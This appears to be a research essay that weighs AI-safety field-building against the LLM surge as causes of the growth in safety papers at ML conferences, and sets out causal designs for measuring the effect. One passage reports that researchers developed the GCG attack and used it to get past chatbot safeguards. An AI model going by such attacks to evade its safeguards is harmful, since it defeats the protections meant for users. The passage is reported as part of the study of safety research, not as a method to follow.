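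The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from AI, did much of the work aimed at conferences. The table combines Ahmed and colleagues' account with three of the center's own publications: *Field Building*, a list of its projects; *AISN #28* (2023), a review of its year; and *$250K in prizes*, the announcement of a prize competition. It also includes two agenda papers and a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research.

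| Date | Effort | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Agenda paper with five problems |
| 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Agenda paper that revised and extended the list |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund grants | Large, but the fund closed when its backer went bankrupt |
| 2022 | Introduction to ML Safety, a course | About 100 people took it online in 2023 |
| Late 2022 | Workshop and competition at NeurIPS | The competition was on finding hidden functions in a model |
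| February 2023 | Free computing for safety researchers | About 200 users by November 2023 |
| February 2023 | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme | $20 million |
| 2023 | Socials at ICML and NeurIPS | About 300 people at each |
| March 2024 | Prizes for safety benchmarks | $250,000 |

The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from the computing cluster. Running large models is expensive, and the Center reports that 70% of the laboratories that answered its survey could not have done their project in its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said it had sped up their work considerably. But the respondents were getting free computing from the Center, and a project that would have been smaller without the cluster might still have led to a paper.

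Researchers had produced 32 papers with the cluster by November 2023, and the Center for AI Safety counts another 77 in 2024. If all 77 had been safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR that year, they would have made up 21% of the 370 safety papers the three conferences accepted. The real share must be lower, because some of the papers appeared elsewhere and some were not clearly about safety. One of the 32, "The Reversal Curse", showed that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

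The strongest example for the fourth premise is the Center's work on attacks. Its researchers helped develop GCG, the token-by-token attack on chatbots, and used it to get past the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. The Center claims that this work created the field of automatic attacks on LLMs. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness make up a quarter of the safety papers in the three-conference count, so if the claim is even partly right, one project influenced far more papers than its authors could have written. The Center also lists DecodingTrust, a safety paper on GPT-4's weaknesses, which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, about seven months before the debate paper won its award at ICML.

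### What the NSF programme paid for

The NSF programme shows that field-builders were trying to bring safety into ordinary university research before ChatGPT existed. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals on 27 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the Alignment Forum, says that the call followed a year of negotiation, which would have begun in about early 2022. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of the total, and the announcement calls its support essential. If that is right, $5 million from a private foundation brought $15 million of public money into the subject.

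The programme also excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Ren and colleagues later raised a similar objection to many safety benchmarks.

However, most of the money went to research that a narrow count leaves out. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, including a monitor that can take over from a self-driving car or home robot, tests of power systems under rare conditions, and several kinds of safe reinforcement learning. At most two of the 11 concern systems like ChatGPT: a Harvard project on theoretical guarantees for generative AI and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois on programs that generate sequences. Much of the rest would count as reliability or general machine learning under Silva and Oduro's rules.

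The first deadline for proposals was in May 2023, so few papers from the programme could have appeared before 2024. The programme may have done a lot for safety research in the broad sense, but it can't explain much of the jump in the narrow share.

### The case for the LLM surge

The rival argument needs no field-builders:

1. From 2023, language models became the subject of a large and growing share of machine learning papers.
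2. Companies released chatbots to the public and needed them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.
3. Researchers go where there are new systems to study, cheap experiments and interested readers.
4. Work on making chatbots obey, breaking their safeguards or explaining their behaviour counts as safety under the narrow definition, whatever its authors' motives.
5. Safety's share would therefore have risen about as much without field-building.

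The first premise is well supported. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL (language) and CVPR (computer vision). The number of papers with a keyword containing "language model" stayed below 340 a year through 2022, then rose more than tenfold in three years. Reinforcement learning grew steadily over the whole period.

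| Year | Papers, five conferences | With a language-model keyword | Share | Safety's share, three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | under 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 18.8% | 6.1% |

These shares are much too low as estimates of how many papers concern language models. In 2025, only 447 of ACL's 4,547 papers, about 10%, have the label "large language models". But *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs, found that by late 2024 more than 75% of ACL papers and over 30% of the arXiv preprints it studied were related to LLMs. PIRA Blog found an LLM or foundation-model theme in 2,260 posters at ICLR 2026, or 41.8%. Khanbayov and Kurban's method keeps only a few phrases for each paper, so it probably misses many papers that use a language model but have a different main topic. Their figures are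 still useful for dating the rise and estimating how steep it was.

Some of the newcomers to the three conferences were already language specialists. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracked active researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. They published about 4% of their papers at general machine learning conferences before LLMs and 31% by 2025. These researchers brought their work on language models with them, and some of it could count as safety research without anyone recruiting them into safety.

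The demand in the second premise sustains itself. A chatbot that gives bomb-making instructions publicly embarrasses its developer, and anyone with a web browser can look for such failures. When researchers publish an attack, others have a reason to propose a defence, which then becomes a new target.

### Did safety outgrow language models?

If the surge in language-model research explains all the growth in safety research, safety papers should have grown about as fast as language-model papers. The comparison depends on the starting year. From 2023 to 2025, safety's share of papers rose 4.0-fold, much faster than the 2.4-fold rise in the share with a language-model keyword. From 2022 to 2025, safety's share rose 6.3-fold and the language-model share at least 4.8-fold, which is proportionally much closer.

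The longer comparison, from 2022, is fairer because by 2023 language-model papers were already growing rapidly and safety papers had hardly begun to. If safety papers had grown as fast as language-model papers from 2022, their share in 2025 would have been at least 4.6%, rather than the actual 6.1%. Even this gap could be due to chance, because with only 48 safety papers in 2022, the underlying rise in safety's share could be anywhere from 4.8-fold to 8.6-fold.

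A simple formula shows what is left to explain. Let ℓ be the share of all papers that are about language models, *q* the fraction of those that are about safety, and *r* the fraction of all other papers that are about safety. Safety's share is then

$$s=\ell q+(1-\ell)r$$

The surge clearly raised ℓ, the share of papers about language models. The dispute is mainly about *q*, the share of those papers that are about safety. At ICLR 2026, *q* was about 20% if safety's share of all papers was 8.3% and nearly all safety papers were about language models. Field-building could have raised *q* by persuading people who worked on language models to study safety. Chatbots could also have raised it without field-building, because a model with millions of users has failures that a laboratory model doesn't.

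*LLLMs* gives some support to the second possibility. It surveys research on limitations of all kinds, and the share of LLM papers about them rose steadily both at ACL and on arXiv. Researchers were evidently becoming more interested in these models' flaws in general, as one would expect when a technology matures. Strauss and colleagues found that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, or one in eight, concerned safety and reliability. That is a large fraction, but some of those companies had founders who were already worried about AI risk, so it doesn't show what other companies would have done.

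### The comparison with ethics

Ethics research provides the best argument that language models alone don't explain safety's growth. Chatbots can produce stereotypes and leak private data as well as give bomb-making instructions, so ethics researchers had as much new material as safety researchers. Yet ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers at the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study, while safety's share rose 13-fold. In 2025, safety overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Ethics researchers hadn't withdrawn to their own conferences, since two thirds of their papers appeared at the same machine learning and language conferences as safety papers.

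The 13-fold figure exaggerates the contrast, because ethics started with a much larger share of papers. A 13-fold rise would have taken ethics to about 60% of all papers. Safety still gained much more in percentage points, 5.9 compared with about 1.4 for ethics.

Those who favour the field-building explanation would argue that the difference between safety and ethics must come from something only safety had, most obviously a well-funded effort to recruit researchers. Supporters of the language-model explanation can point to at least three other differences between the two fields.

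Ethics researchers took up language models largely in place of older subjects. Silva and Oduro found one race-focused paper on generative models in 2020 and about 37 in 2025, when there were 69 race-focused ethics papers in all. An established subject can take up a new technology without growing as a share of the conference, but a subject that starts near zero has little older work to replace.

Safety research also suits the usual methods of machine learning better than ethics research does. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and ethics papers are about ten times as likely to include a study of people. A language-model researcher can run a jailbreak benchmark with existing skills and equipment, but recruiting and interviewing participants takes other skills and usually more time.

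Finally, the classification rules move some work on language models from ethics to safety. Silva and Oduro normally class social bias in language models as ethics, but they class it as safety if the paper treats it mainly as a problem for red-teaming, harmlessness tests or guardrails. They also class privacy protection methods as ethics, but class attacks that extract training data from language models as safety. Nobody has published how many papers these rules affect.

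Ethics had field-building too, since its researchers founded their own conferences, such as FAccT. The comparison therefore makes it unlikely that language models increased research on all of AI's harms equally, but it doesn't show what favoured safety. Companies may have wanted different things from the two fields. Silva and Oduro note that most companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination. That looks like commercial demand for safety research, but people from the safety community helped shape companies' priorities, so field-building may have contributed to that demand.

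### Which subjects grew

The mix of subjects seems to fit the surge in language models better than it fits field-building. Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards are all useful to a company with a chatbot, and all grew quickly. Control, scheming and model organisms, which get most of their support from the safety ecosystem, remained tiny. If field-builders' recruitment had driven the growth, one would expect more papers on the subjects that they thought most important and that nobody else was funding.

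One good reply from field-builders is that they never limited themselves to subjects without commercial value. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) prominently features circuit breakers, a method that interrupts a model when it starts to produce dangerous output. In a jailbreaking competition, participants needed 20,000 attempts to defeat a model trained with it. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2024, and any chatbot developer could use the method. A classifier would put the paper with the product-friendly ones, although a field-building organisation did the work.

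Conference papers are also a poor measure of work on the ecosystem's favourite subjects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own, apart from academia. They may publish work on scheming elsewhere. If so, field-building may still have produced research on these subjects, but it is a weaker explanation of growth at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which is what the counts measure.

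Interpretability, the largest subject, is harder to attribute to either explanation. Commenters on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about whether the safety community deserves credit for it. One argued that companies have a market incentive to understand their models and would have done the research anyway. Another replied by comparing companies' citation counts with an outside rating of their safety practices. If companies that take safety more seriously also publish more influential interpretability research, commercial interest may not be the whole explanation, though those companies might just have better researchers.

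The market argument seems weaker for interpretability than for jailbreaks. A company loses customers if its chatbot misbehaves, but it can usually fix the behaviour by further training without knowing what happens inside the network. Scientific curiosity is a more likely alternative to field-building as an explanation for the growth of interpretability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who found growth in safety papers from 2016, assume that the spread of deep learning was partly responsible, and large neural networks puzzled researchers long before people could chat with them.

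### Why the timing cannot decide

The two explanations are hard to separate because so much happened within about a year. The Center for AI Safety opened its computing cluster and NSF published its call in February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center's one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. In November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up a government institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced an institute of its own.

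All of these events could have influenced papers in the 2024 proceedings, but few could have had much effect on those of 2023, because authors submitted papers months before each meeting. We would expect the same pattern from earlier field-building, since a student who joined a training programme in 2022 might well have published a first conference paper in 2024. Annual counts can't separate causes that are a few months apart.

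Growth before ChatGPT is a little more informative. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022, when field-building was under way and the public had hardly heard of language models. ChatGPT didn't cause this threefold rise, which gives some support to the field-building explanation. But the rise was less than one percentage point, from a starting count of nine papers, and researchers already had language models to study.

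The events also influenced one another. The statement on extinction risk made front pages partly because readers had just tried ChatGPT. Field-builders changed their plans too. The NeurIPS competition that the Center helped to run was about hidden functions in neural networks in 2022, and in 2023 it added a track on red-teaming LLMs. Some field-building was therefore an effect of the surge, so a rise in grants or prizes after 2022 can't count as an independent cause.

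### Learning from human feedback

Influence also ran the other way. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of preference training for goals that nobody can write down. People compared pairs of short clips of the system's behavior, a network learned to predict their choices, and the system then learned to get high scores from that network. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

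Two of the paper's authors, Christiano and Dario Amodei, had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four others a year earlier. The work responded to a safety problem: a system that pursues a badly written goal may do something its designers never intended.

OpenAI later applied the same idea to language models. Ouyang and colleagues, again including Christiano, reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with similar methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the use of human feedback to make LLMs follow instructions among the most influential contributions to safety.

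So research that began as an attempt to make AI safer helped turn language models into a product, and that product helped cause the LLM surge. If field-building contributed to that research, it also helped cause the surge. Subtracting the effect of language models before estimating the effect of field-building would then remove part of field-building's effect.

How much this matters depends on two questions. One is whether the research counts as field-building. Christiano and colleagues were doing research as employees of AI companies, which is different from running a fellowship. But their work was at least connected to field-building, since *Concrete Problems* set out a research agenda, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, largely to gain influence over its approach to safety.

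The surge would probably have happened without human feedback, though perhaps later. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and training on examples of good answers partly achieves this. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* also dates the turning point in language researchers' move to general conferences to between 2020 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. Bringing the surge forward would be an awkward success for field-builders to claim, since faster progress on chatbots also left less time to prepare for their dangers.

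### The mixed view

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that early field-building supplied problems, methods and a few trained people, which the surge then multiplied. This accounts for the small but real growth before 2023, the jump afterwards, and the large majority of new papers with no recorded tie to the ecosystem. It also explains why safety grew so much more than ethics, if safety researchers already had problems that suited language models and could be studied with only a computer.

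If the two causes multiply each other, there is no single answer to how much of the growth each one caused. Suppose the conferences would have accepted these numbers of safety papers in four different histories:

| | Without the surge | With the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Without field-building | 10 | 100 |
| With field-building | 20 | 200 |

Field-building adds 10 papers without the surge and 100 with it. The surge adds 90 papers without field-building and 180 with it. Together they add 190. If we remove one cause at a time from the actual history, we credit 100 papers to field-building and 180 to the surge. Both figures are correct, since each measures the effect of one cause when the other is present. They add up to more than 190 because 90 of the papers needed both causes and are counted twice.

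The numbers are invented, and the real multiplier for field-building could be close to one. It probably also varies by subject. Researchers who attacked image classifiers already had the skills to attack chatbots, and many would have done so even if no safety organisation had existed. Scalable oversight is a better candidate for a large multiplier. *Concrete Problems* included it among its five problems when no AI system did work that people found hard to check, and the three-conference count now includes 164 papers on it. But some of the credit depends on how many of those papers study the original problem rather than just use its name.

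## How the effect of field-building could be measured

Nobody seems to have measured how many safety papers field-building caused, although much of the data needed already exists. The most convincing study would probably compare people who narrowly got into a safety fellowship with people who narrowly missed out. But it would show only the fellowship's effect on its fellows. Most recent safety papers have no recorded tie to the safety ecosystem, so any large effect of field-building on the conferences must have come mainly through people who received no field-building money.

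### Defining the effect

The **counterfactual** is what the number of safety papers would have been had field-building not taken place. If *S*ₜ is the number that the conferences accepted in year *t*, and *S*ₜ⁰ is the counterfactual number, then the effect of field-building in that year is

$$E_t=S_t-S_t^{0}$$

Anyone can count *S*ₜ. Researchers can only estimate *S*ₜ⁰, usually from people, subjects or years that field-building reached less.

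"No field-building" could mean removing only the fellowships of the past few years, or all field-building since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The second is much harder to reason about, because it might also remove some of the research on human feedback that led to ChatGPT, and so delay the LLM surge. The first is more useful to a funder, who has to decide about the next programme.

Field-building may also bring forward papers that somebody would have written anyway. Suppose that without it, safety's share of papers at the three conferences had followed the same path one year late. The share in 2025 would then have been 4.2% instead of 6.1%, or about 509 papers instead of 744. Field-building would account for the other 235 papers, nearly a third of that year's total, but its yearly effect would fall to zero once the share levelled off. Data ending in 2025 couldn't show whether the increase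 was temporary or permanent.

A count of safety papers misses some effects of field-building. If a fellowship moves a researcher from jailbreaks to AI control, the count stays the same, even though the funder may have wanted that change.

Quality can even fall as quantity rises. The United States launched a national nanotechnology programme in 2000 and spent about $20.9 billion on it through the 2015 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Jung and Lee (2013), in *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research*, compared the nanotechnology patents of American universities with those of other research institutions in the United States and abroad. After the programme began, the universities drew more on knowledge from industry, narrowed their research, moved into novel technologies less often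 and became less likely to produce breakthroughs.

The same might not happen in AI safety. Jung and Lee describe the nanotechnology programme as an attempt to commercialise a technology, and few safety grants have that aim. The programme was also far larger. Public records show $2.8 billion in AI safety grants since 2003, which would have funded the programme for about two years. Still, a funder who looked only at the number of nanotechnology patents would have missed these changes, and a count of safety papers would miss any similar changes in AI safety.

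### Separating language models from interest in safety

Before estimating any effect, it helps to know how much of the growth comes only from a change in the mix of papers. Safety's share is again *s* = ℓ*q* + (1 − ℓ)*r*, where ℓ is the share of papers on language models, and *q* and *r* are the safety shares among those papers and among all others.

Take an invented case in which 15% of language-model papers and 0.5% of other papers are about safety, and neither rate ever changes. Language-model papers grow from 5% of the total to 40%. Safety's share is then

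$$0.05\times0.15+0.95\times0.005\approx1.2\%\quad\text{before, and}\quad0.40\times0.15+0.60\times0.005=6.3\%\quad\text{after.}$$

The share rises fivefold, even though researchers in each group are no more interested in safety than before. The actual share rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 6.1% in 2025, so the surge alone could in principle produce about this much growth.

If the inner rates change too, one can split the growth using the average of each quantity over the two years, which the bars denote:

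$$\Delta s=\Delta\ell\,(\bar q-\bar r)+\bar\ell\,\Delta q+(1-\bar\ell)\,\Delta r$$

Suppose *q* doubles from 10% to 20% while everything else stays as in the first example. Safety's share then rises from 1.0% to 8.3%, which happen to be the real figures for 2022 and 2026. Of the 7.3-point rise, 5.1 points come from the growth of language-model research and 2.2 from the rise in *q*. Using averages divides the papers that needed both changes between these two causes. If *q* had stayed at 10%, the growth of language-model research would have added only 3.3 points.

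Filling in the formula would require labeling every paper by whether it is about safety and whether it is about language models. The safety labels from the three-conference count are public for all 55,794 papers, along with the prompts and code. A second pass over the same titles and abstracts would supply the language-model labels.

The early years matter most, and measuring *q* for them would take little work. The count has 48 safety papers for 2022. Assuming about 250 of that year's papers were on language models, as in the 5% example, *q* was 15% if 38 of the safety papers were among them and 4% if only 10 were. By ICLR 2026 *q* was roughly 20%, so it rose by a third in the first case and fivefold in the second. Reading the 48 abstracts would largely settle which case is closer.

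A large rise in *q* still wouldn't prove that field-building worked, because the spread of chatbots could have raised it too.

A flat *q* wouldn't prove that field-building failed, either. Language models attracted thousands of researchers with no particular interest in safety, and their arrival might have lowered the rate if nobody had been recruiting for safety. The formula shows where the growth happened, but finding the cause requires a comparison with people or subjects that field-building didn't reach.

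### Spillover

**Spillover**, the effect of a grant on people who did not receive it, complicates every such comparison. For example, a funded laboratory might publish an attack that a dozen unfunded laboratories try to defend against.

Suppose grants raise the output of 10 laboratories from two safety papers a year to five, and the results inspire 40 neighbouring laboratories to go from two to three. The grants caused 70 extra papers a year. A study that uses the neighbours as its comparison group would subtract their increase of one paper from the funded laboratories' increase of three, and so attribute to the grants only two papers per funded laboratory, or 20 in total.

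Spillovers can be this large in practice. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small firms. Only some states match such grants, so firms received different amounts for reasons that had little to do with their technology. For every patent by a grant recipient, others who benefited from the work produced three more, many of them in technical areas quite different from those the grants targeted.

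The ratio comes from patents and may not hold for conference papers, but it shows how much the estimate depends on spillover. In 2026, 150 safety papers had a recorded tie to the ecosystem. If none of them would have existed without field-building and each led to three others, field-building caused 600 of that year's 999 safety papers. If authors would have written half of the 150 anyway and the other half led to no others, field-building caused 75.

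Spillover can also be negative. When few people are qualified to do a kind of research, new money may raise their pay without adding to their number. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility about innovation policy in general. In AI safety, a group might use a new grant to hire a researcher away from an unfunded safety project, gaining a paper that the other project loses.

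### Comparing safety with other subjects

A **difference-in-differences** study compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one:

$$\text{effect}=(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

Here *T* could be safety's share of papers and *C* the share of a comparison subject. The method assumes that without field-building, both shares would have changed by the same amount.

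The obvious comparison groups are the other classes in Silva and Oduro's data. Ethics rose from about 4.6% of papers in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025, a gain of 1.4 points, while safety gained 5.9. If safety would have gained the same number of points as ethics without field-building, the effect of field-building is 4.5 points. If safety would instead have grown in the same proportion as ethics, it would have reached only about 0.6%, and the effect is nearly 6 points. Neither estimate is very reliable, because ethics had field-builders of its own and its methods are less suited to language models.

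Reliability research is closer to safety in its methods but would probably be a worse comparison. A researcher who moves from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots might write one fewer reliability paper and one more safety paper, which widens the gap between the two counts by two.

A better comparison would be other problems with language models that had no comparable recruitment effort, such as their poor performance in less common languages. These subjects had the same surge and much the same pool of researchers. Another method, synthetic control, would compare safety with a weighted mix of such subjects, chosen to track it closely before 2023. But safety's record before 2023 consists of only 114 papers over four years, so many different mixes would fit it about equally well.

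Spillover can bias the estimate in either direction. If safety funding also produced tools that researchers in the comparison subjects used, those subjects would grow and the effect would look too small. If researchers left the comparison subjects to work on safety, those subjects would shrink and the effect would look too large.

### What a new tool did to motion-sensing research

Difference-in-differences works best when something arrives suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the research. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) studies one such case, the launch of Microsoft's Kinect, a games controller that tracks players' movements. Microsoft launched it in November 2010 for $150, when research cameras with a similar purpose cost $10,000 to $20,000. Within a week, a student had released software that let anyone connect a Kinect to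 a computer, and tasks that had required specialist programming became easy.

Furman and Teodoridis used a database of publications in computer science and electrical engineering. They compared researchers who published on motion sensing with others who had similar earlier records of output, co-authors and range of topics. The table gives average papers per researcher per year.

| Group | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 |
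|---|---|---|
| Already in motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Their matched comparison group | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Entered motion sensing after Kinect | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Their matched comparison group | 1.09 | 1.02 |

Their full model also controls for career stage and fixed differences between researchers. In that model, Kinect raised output by 9% for people already in the area and by 65% for the newcomers.

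Furman and Teodoridis also measured how far researchers moved between topics. They used an algorithm to sort each year's abstracts into topics by the words they contained, then added up the distances between a researcher's topics in one year and the next. The newcomers' average score rose from 3.0 to 5.6, while their comparison group's rose from 2.7 to 3.6. The average for people already in the area rose from 3.5 to 4.4, hardly more than the rise from 3.1 to 4.0 in their own comparison group.

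The 65% is probably too high. The newcomers are people who published on motion sensing after Kinect came out, so the group leaves out anyone who tried the new tool but published nothing on motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis show that the newcomers' output rose even when motion-sensing papers are excluded, so the papers that define the group don't explain the whole increase. But people whose careers were already taking off may have been more likely to enter a new area. The 9% doesn't have this problem, because membership of that group depends only on what people did before the launch.

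A study of safety should start with everyone who was publishing on machine learning in 2022, including those who never worked on safety. Starting with only the people who wrote a first safety paper after 2023, and measuring how much their work had changed, would repeat the mistake.

Kinect also makes the LLM explanation of safety's growth more plausible. It drew thousands of outsiders into motion-sensing research within four years, mainly by offering a low price and reducing the need for expertise. Chatbots offered safety researchers similar advantages. But we can't estimate the size of the LLM effect from Kinect's, because motion sensing had no counterpart to the safety fellowships.

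### Grants and programmes with a date

An **event study** lines up laboratories or universities by the date on which each received support, and asks what happened to their output in the years on either side:

$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\sum_{k\ne-1}\beta_k\,[\,t-g_i=k\,]+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of safety papers from laboratory *i* in year *t*, and *g* is the year its support began. The α term accounts for lasting differences between laboratories, and γ accounts for anything that affected all of them in a given year, such as the release of ChatGPT. Each β gives the difference *k* years after the support began, relative to the year before it. The βs for earlier years should be close to zero. If they are rising, the laboratories were moving into safety before the support began.

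The method needs support that began at different times in different places. It might work for the founding of student safety groups at universities or for access to the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster. The 11 projects from the National Science Foundation's first round are too few, and they began at about the same time. A single event such as the 2023 statement on extinction risk can't be studied this way, because it reached everyone at once and γ would absorb its effect.

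Good dates don't solve the problem that funders don't choose laboratories at random. Kyle Myers's research on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggests how serious this problem is. NIH sometimes invites proposals on a topic it has chosen. Myers measured how similar each invitation was to a scientist's earlier work, looked at who applied, and modelled how scientists weigh the money against the likely competition. According to an early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls one standard deviation a small difference in practice.

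The abstract of the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), omits that figure but still concludes that switching costs are large. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to an invitation had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less than similarity.

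If machine learning researchers behave the same way, safety grants went mostly to people whose work was already close to safety. Comparing grantees' work before and after their grants would then attribute to the grants a direction the grantees had already chosen. The first NSF projects averaged about $1 million each in total, which by Myers's early figure would pay for one year of a modest change in one scientist's research direction.

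It probably takes less money to get machine learning researchers to change topics than biomedical researchers, because they don't need new animals or equipment. Many field-building programmes also aim at students, who have less to give up. The surge may have reduced the amount needed further. In 2019, a machine translation researcher's work had little in common with most safety topics, but by 2024 the same person was probably working with the models that safety researchers study. If similarity between a researcher's current work and the new topic matters as much as Myers found, a given grant would have redirected more people after the surge than before it. This is one way the two causes could multiply each other's effects.

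Myers's results also somewhat support targeted funding, because the scientists who pursued these grants appear to have been more productive than others, perhaps by enough to outweigh the extra cost.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 came close to a natural experiment in AI safety funding. The fund collapsed because its backer went bankrupt, which had nothing to do with the merits of its grantees. Some grantees had already received their money, while others had only been promised it. Comparing the two groups' later papers would avoid much of the selection problem, and both groups were exposed to ChatGPT's release in the same month. The most likely flaw in this comparison is that other funders supported the most promising unpaid projects.

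Spillover usually makes an event study understate the effect. The comparison group is laboratories still waiting for support, and they can read the papers of those that already have it. If they respond by starting safety work, the gap between the groups narrows.

### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants and admits everyone above a certain score *c*. People just above the line should be nearly identical to people just below it, so any later difference in their output is probably due to the fellowship. Economists call this a regression discontinuity:

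$$\tau=\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[\,y\mid x\,]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[\,y\mid x\,]$$

Here *x* is the applicant's score, and *y* might be the number of safety papers the applicant publishes at the three conferences in the next three years. The data would be easy to assemble for any programme that kept its scores, since the papers are public. Most of the work would be matching applicants to the names on the papers.

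The design assumes that nobody adjusts scores to raise a favoured candidate above the cutoff. In a small programme this may well be false, because mentors often want particular people. Scores from an early stage of selection, such as a coding test taken before anyone has met the candidates, would be better.

Sample size is a bigger obstacle. If 30% of applicants just above the cutoff publish a safety paper and 20% of those just below do, a study would need about 290 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few safety fellowships have that many applicants near the cutoff in one round, so several programmes would have to pool many rounds.

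Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship, which would shrink the difference. The result therefore measures only what a place on this programme added, given that others existed. That may be what a funder needs to know, but it provides little evidence about what would have happened with no programmes at all.

A comparison at the cut-off also measures the effect only on marginal applicants, who aren't typical. The strongest applicants might have published on safety anyway, or they might have gained the most from a good mentor.

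Of the four designs, this one is the most credible for direct effects and the worst at detecting indirect ones. Both groups applied to a safety fellowship, so both had heard of the field, presumably read some of its papers and perhaps taken one of its courses. Any effect of that exposure cancels out in the comparison. If a fellow later writes a paper with a rejected applicant, the difference between the groups shrinks further. Competition has the opposite effect. If a mentor takes one person instead of another, the papers the rejected person doesn't write as a result make the fellowship look better for the field than it was.

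### Where the authors came from

The last design works backwards from finished papers. One could take the 804 safety papers from 2026 with no recorded tie to the ecosystem and list their authors' earlier publications. Someone who published attacks on image classifiers in 2021 and on chatbots in 2024 probably didn't need a fellowship to make the change. Field-building is more likely to have influenced someone who moved from protein structure to scalable oversight soon after writing a paper with a former fellow.

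Measuring the distance between topics, as Furman and Teodoridis did, would make this less subjective. If most authors moved only a short distance, the surge had probably brought their old subjects close to safety. If many made long jumps, something else drew them to safety. One would need the same measurements for people who wrote about language models but not safety, because long jumps may have been common across the whole field after 2022.

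The design assumes that people's earlier work predicts what they would have done without field-building. But many authors have little or no earlier work, since first authors are often doctoral students on their first or second paper. Their supervisors' records could be used instead, but a student may have chosen the subject, or even the supervisor, because of a safety course.

Reference lists add some information, but authors also cite famous agendas out of politeness. Interviews might help more. A survey could ask new safety authors how they came to the subject and what they would have worked on otherwise, although answers to the second question are not very reliable.

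Tracing is the only one of the four designs that looks for spillover directly. It can follow a chain from a funded paper to an unfunded author who used its benchmark. It will miss influence that leaves no record, such as a conversation at a workshop, and so will wrongly count some people as independent. But if it treats every chain of citations as influence, it will greatly overstate influence, since nearly everyone in machine learning is a few citations away from a funded paper.

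### The field-builders' own estimates

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models to estimate the cost-effectiveness of field-building programmes, including several it had run. The published estimates include *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and a companion analysis of three events for researchers at NeurIPS.

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other people and subjects count for more or less. A professor's hour is worth ten of a scientist's, and research on trojans (hidden functions in a neural network) is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Work done a year later is worth 20% less. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the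 total without it:

$$\text{benefit}=\sum_{\text{participants}}\left(\text{research years with programme}-\text{research years without}\right)$$

| Programme | Cost | Benefit (research years) | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
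| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| NeurIPS competition on trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

By these figures, the social was about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. Much of the difference comes from the social's low cost per person, about $15.

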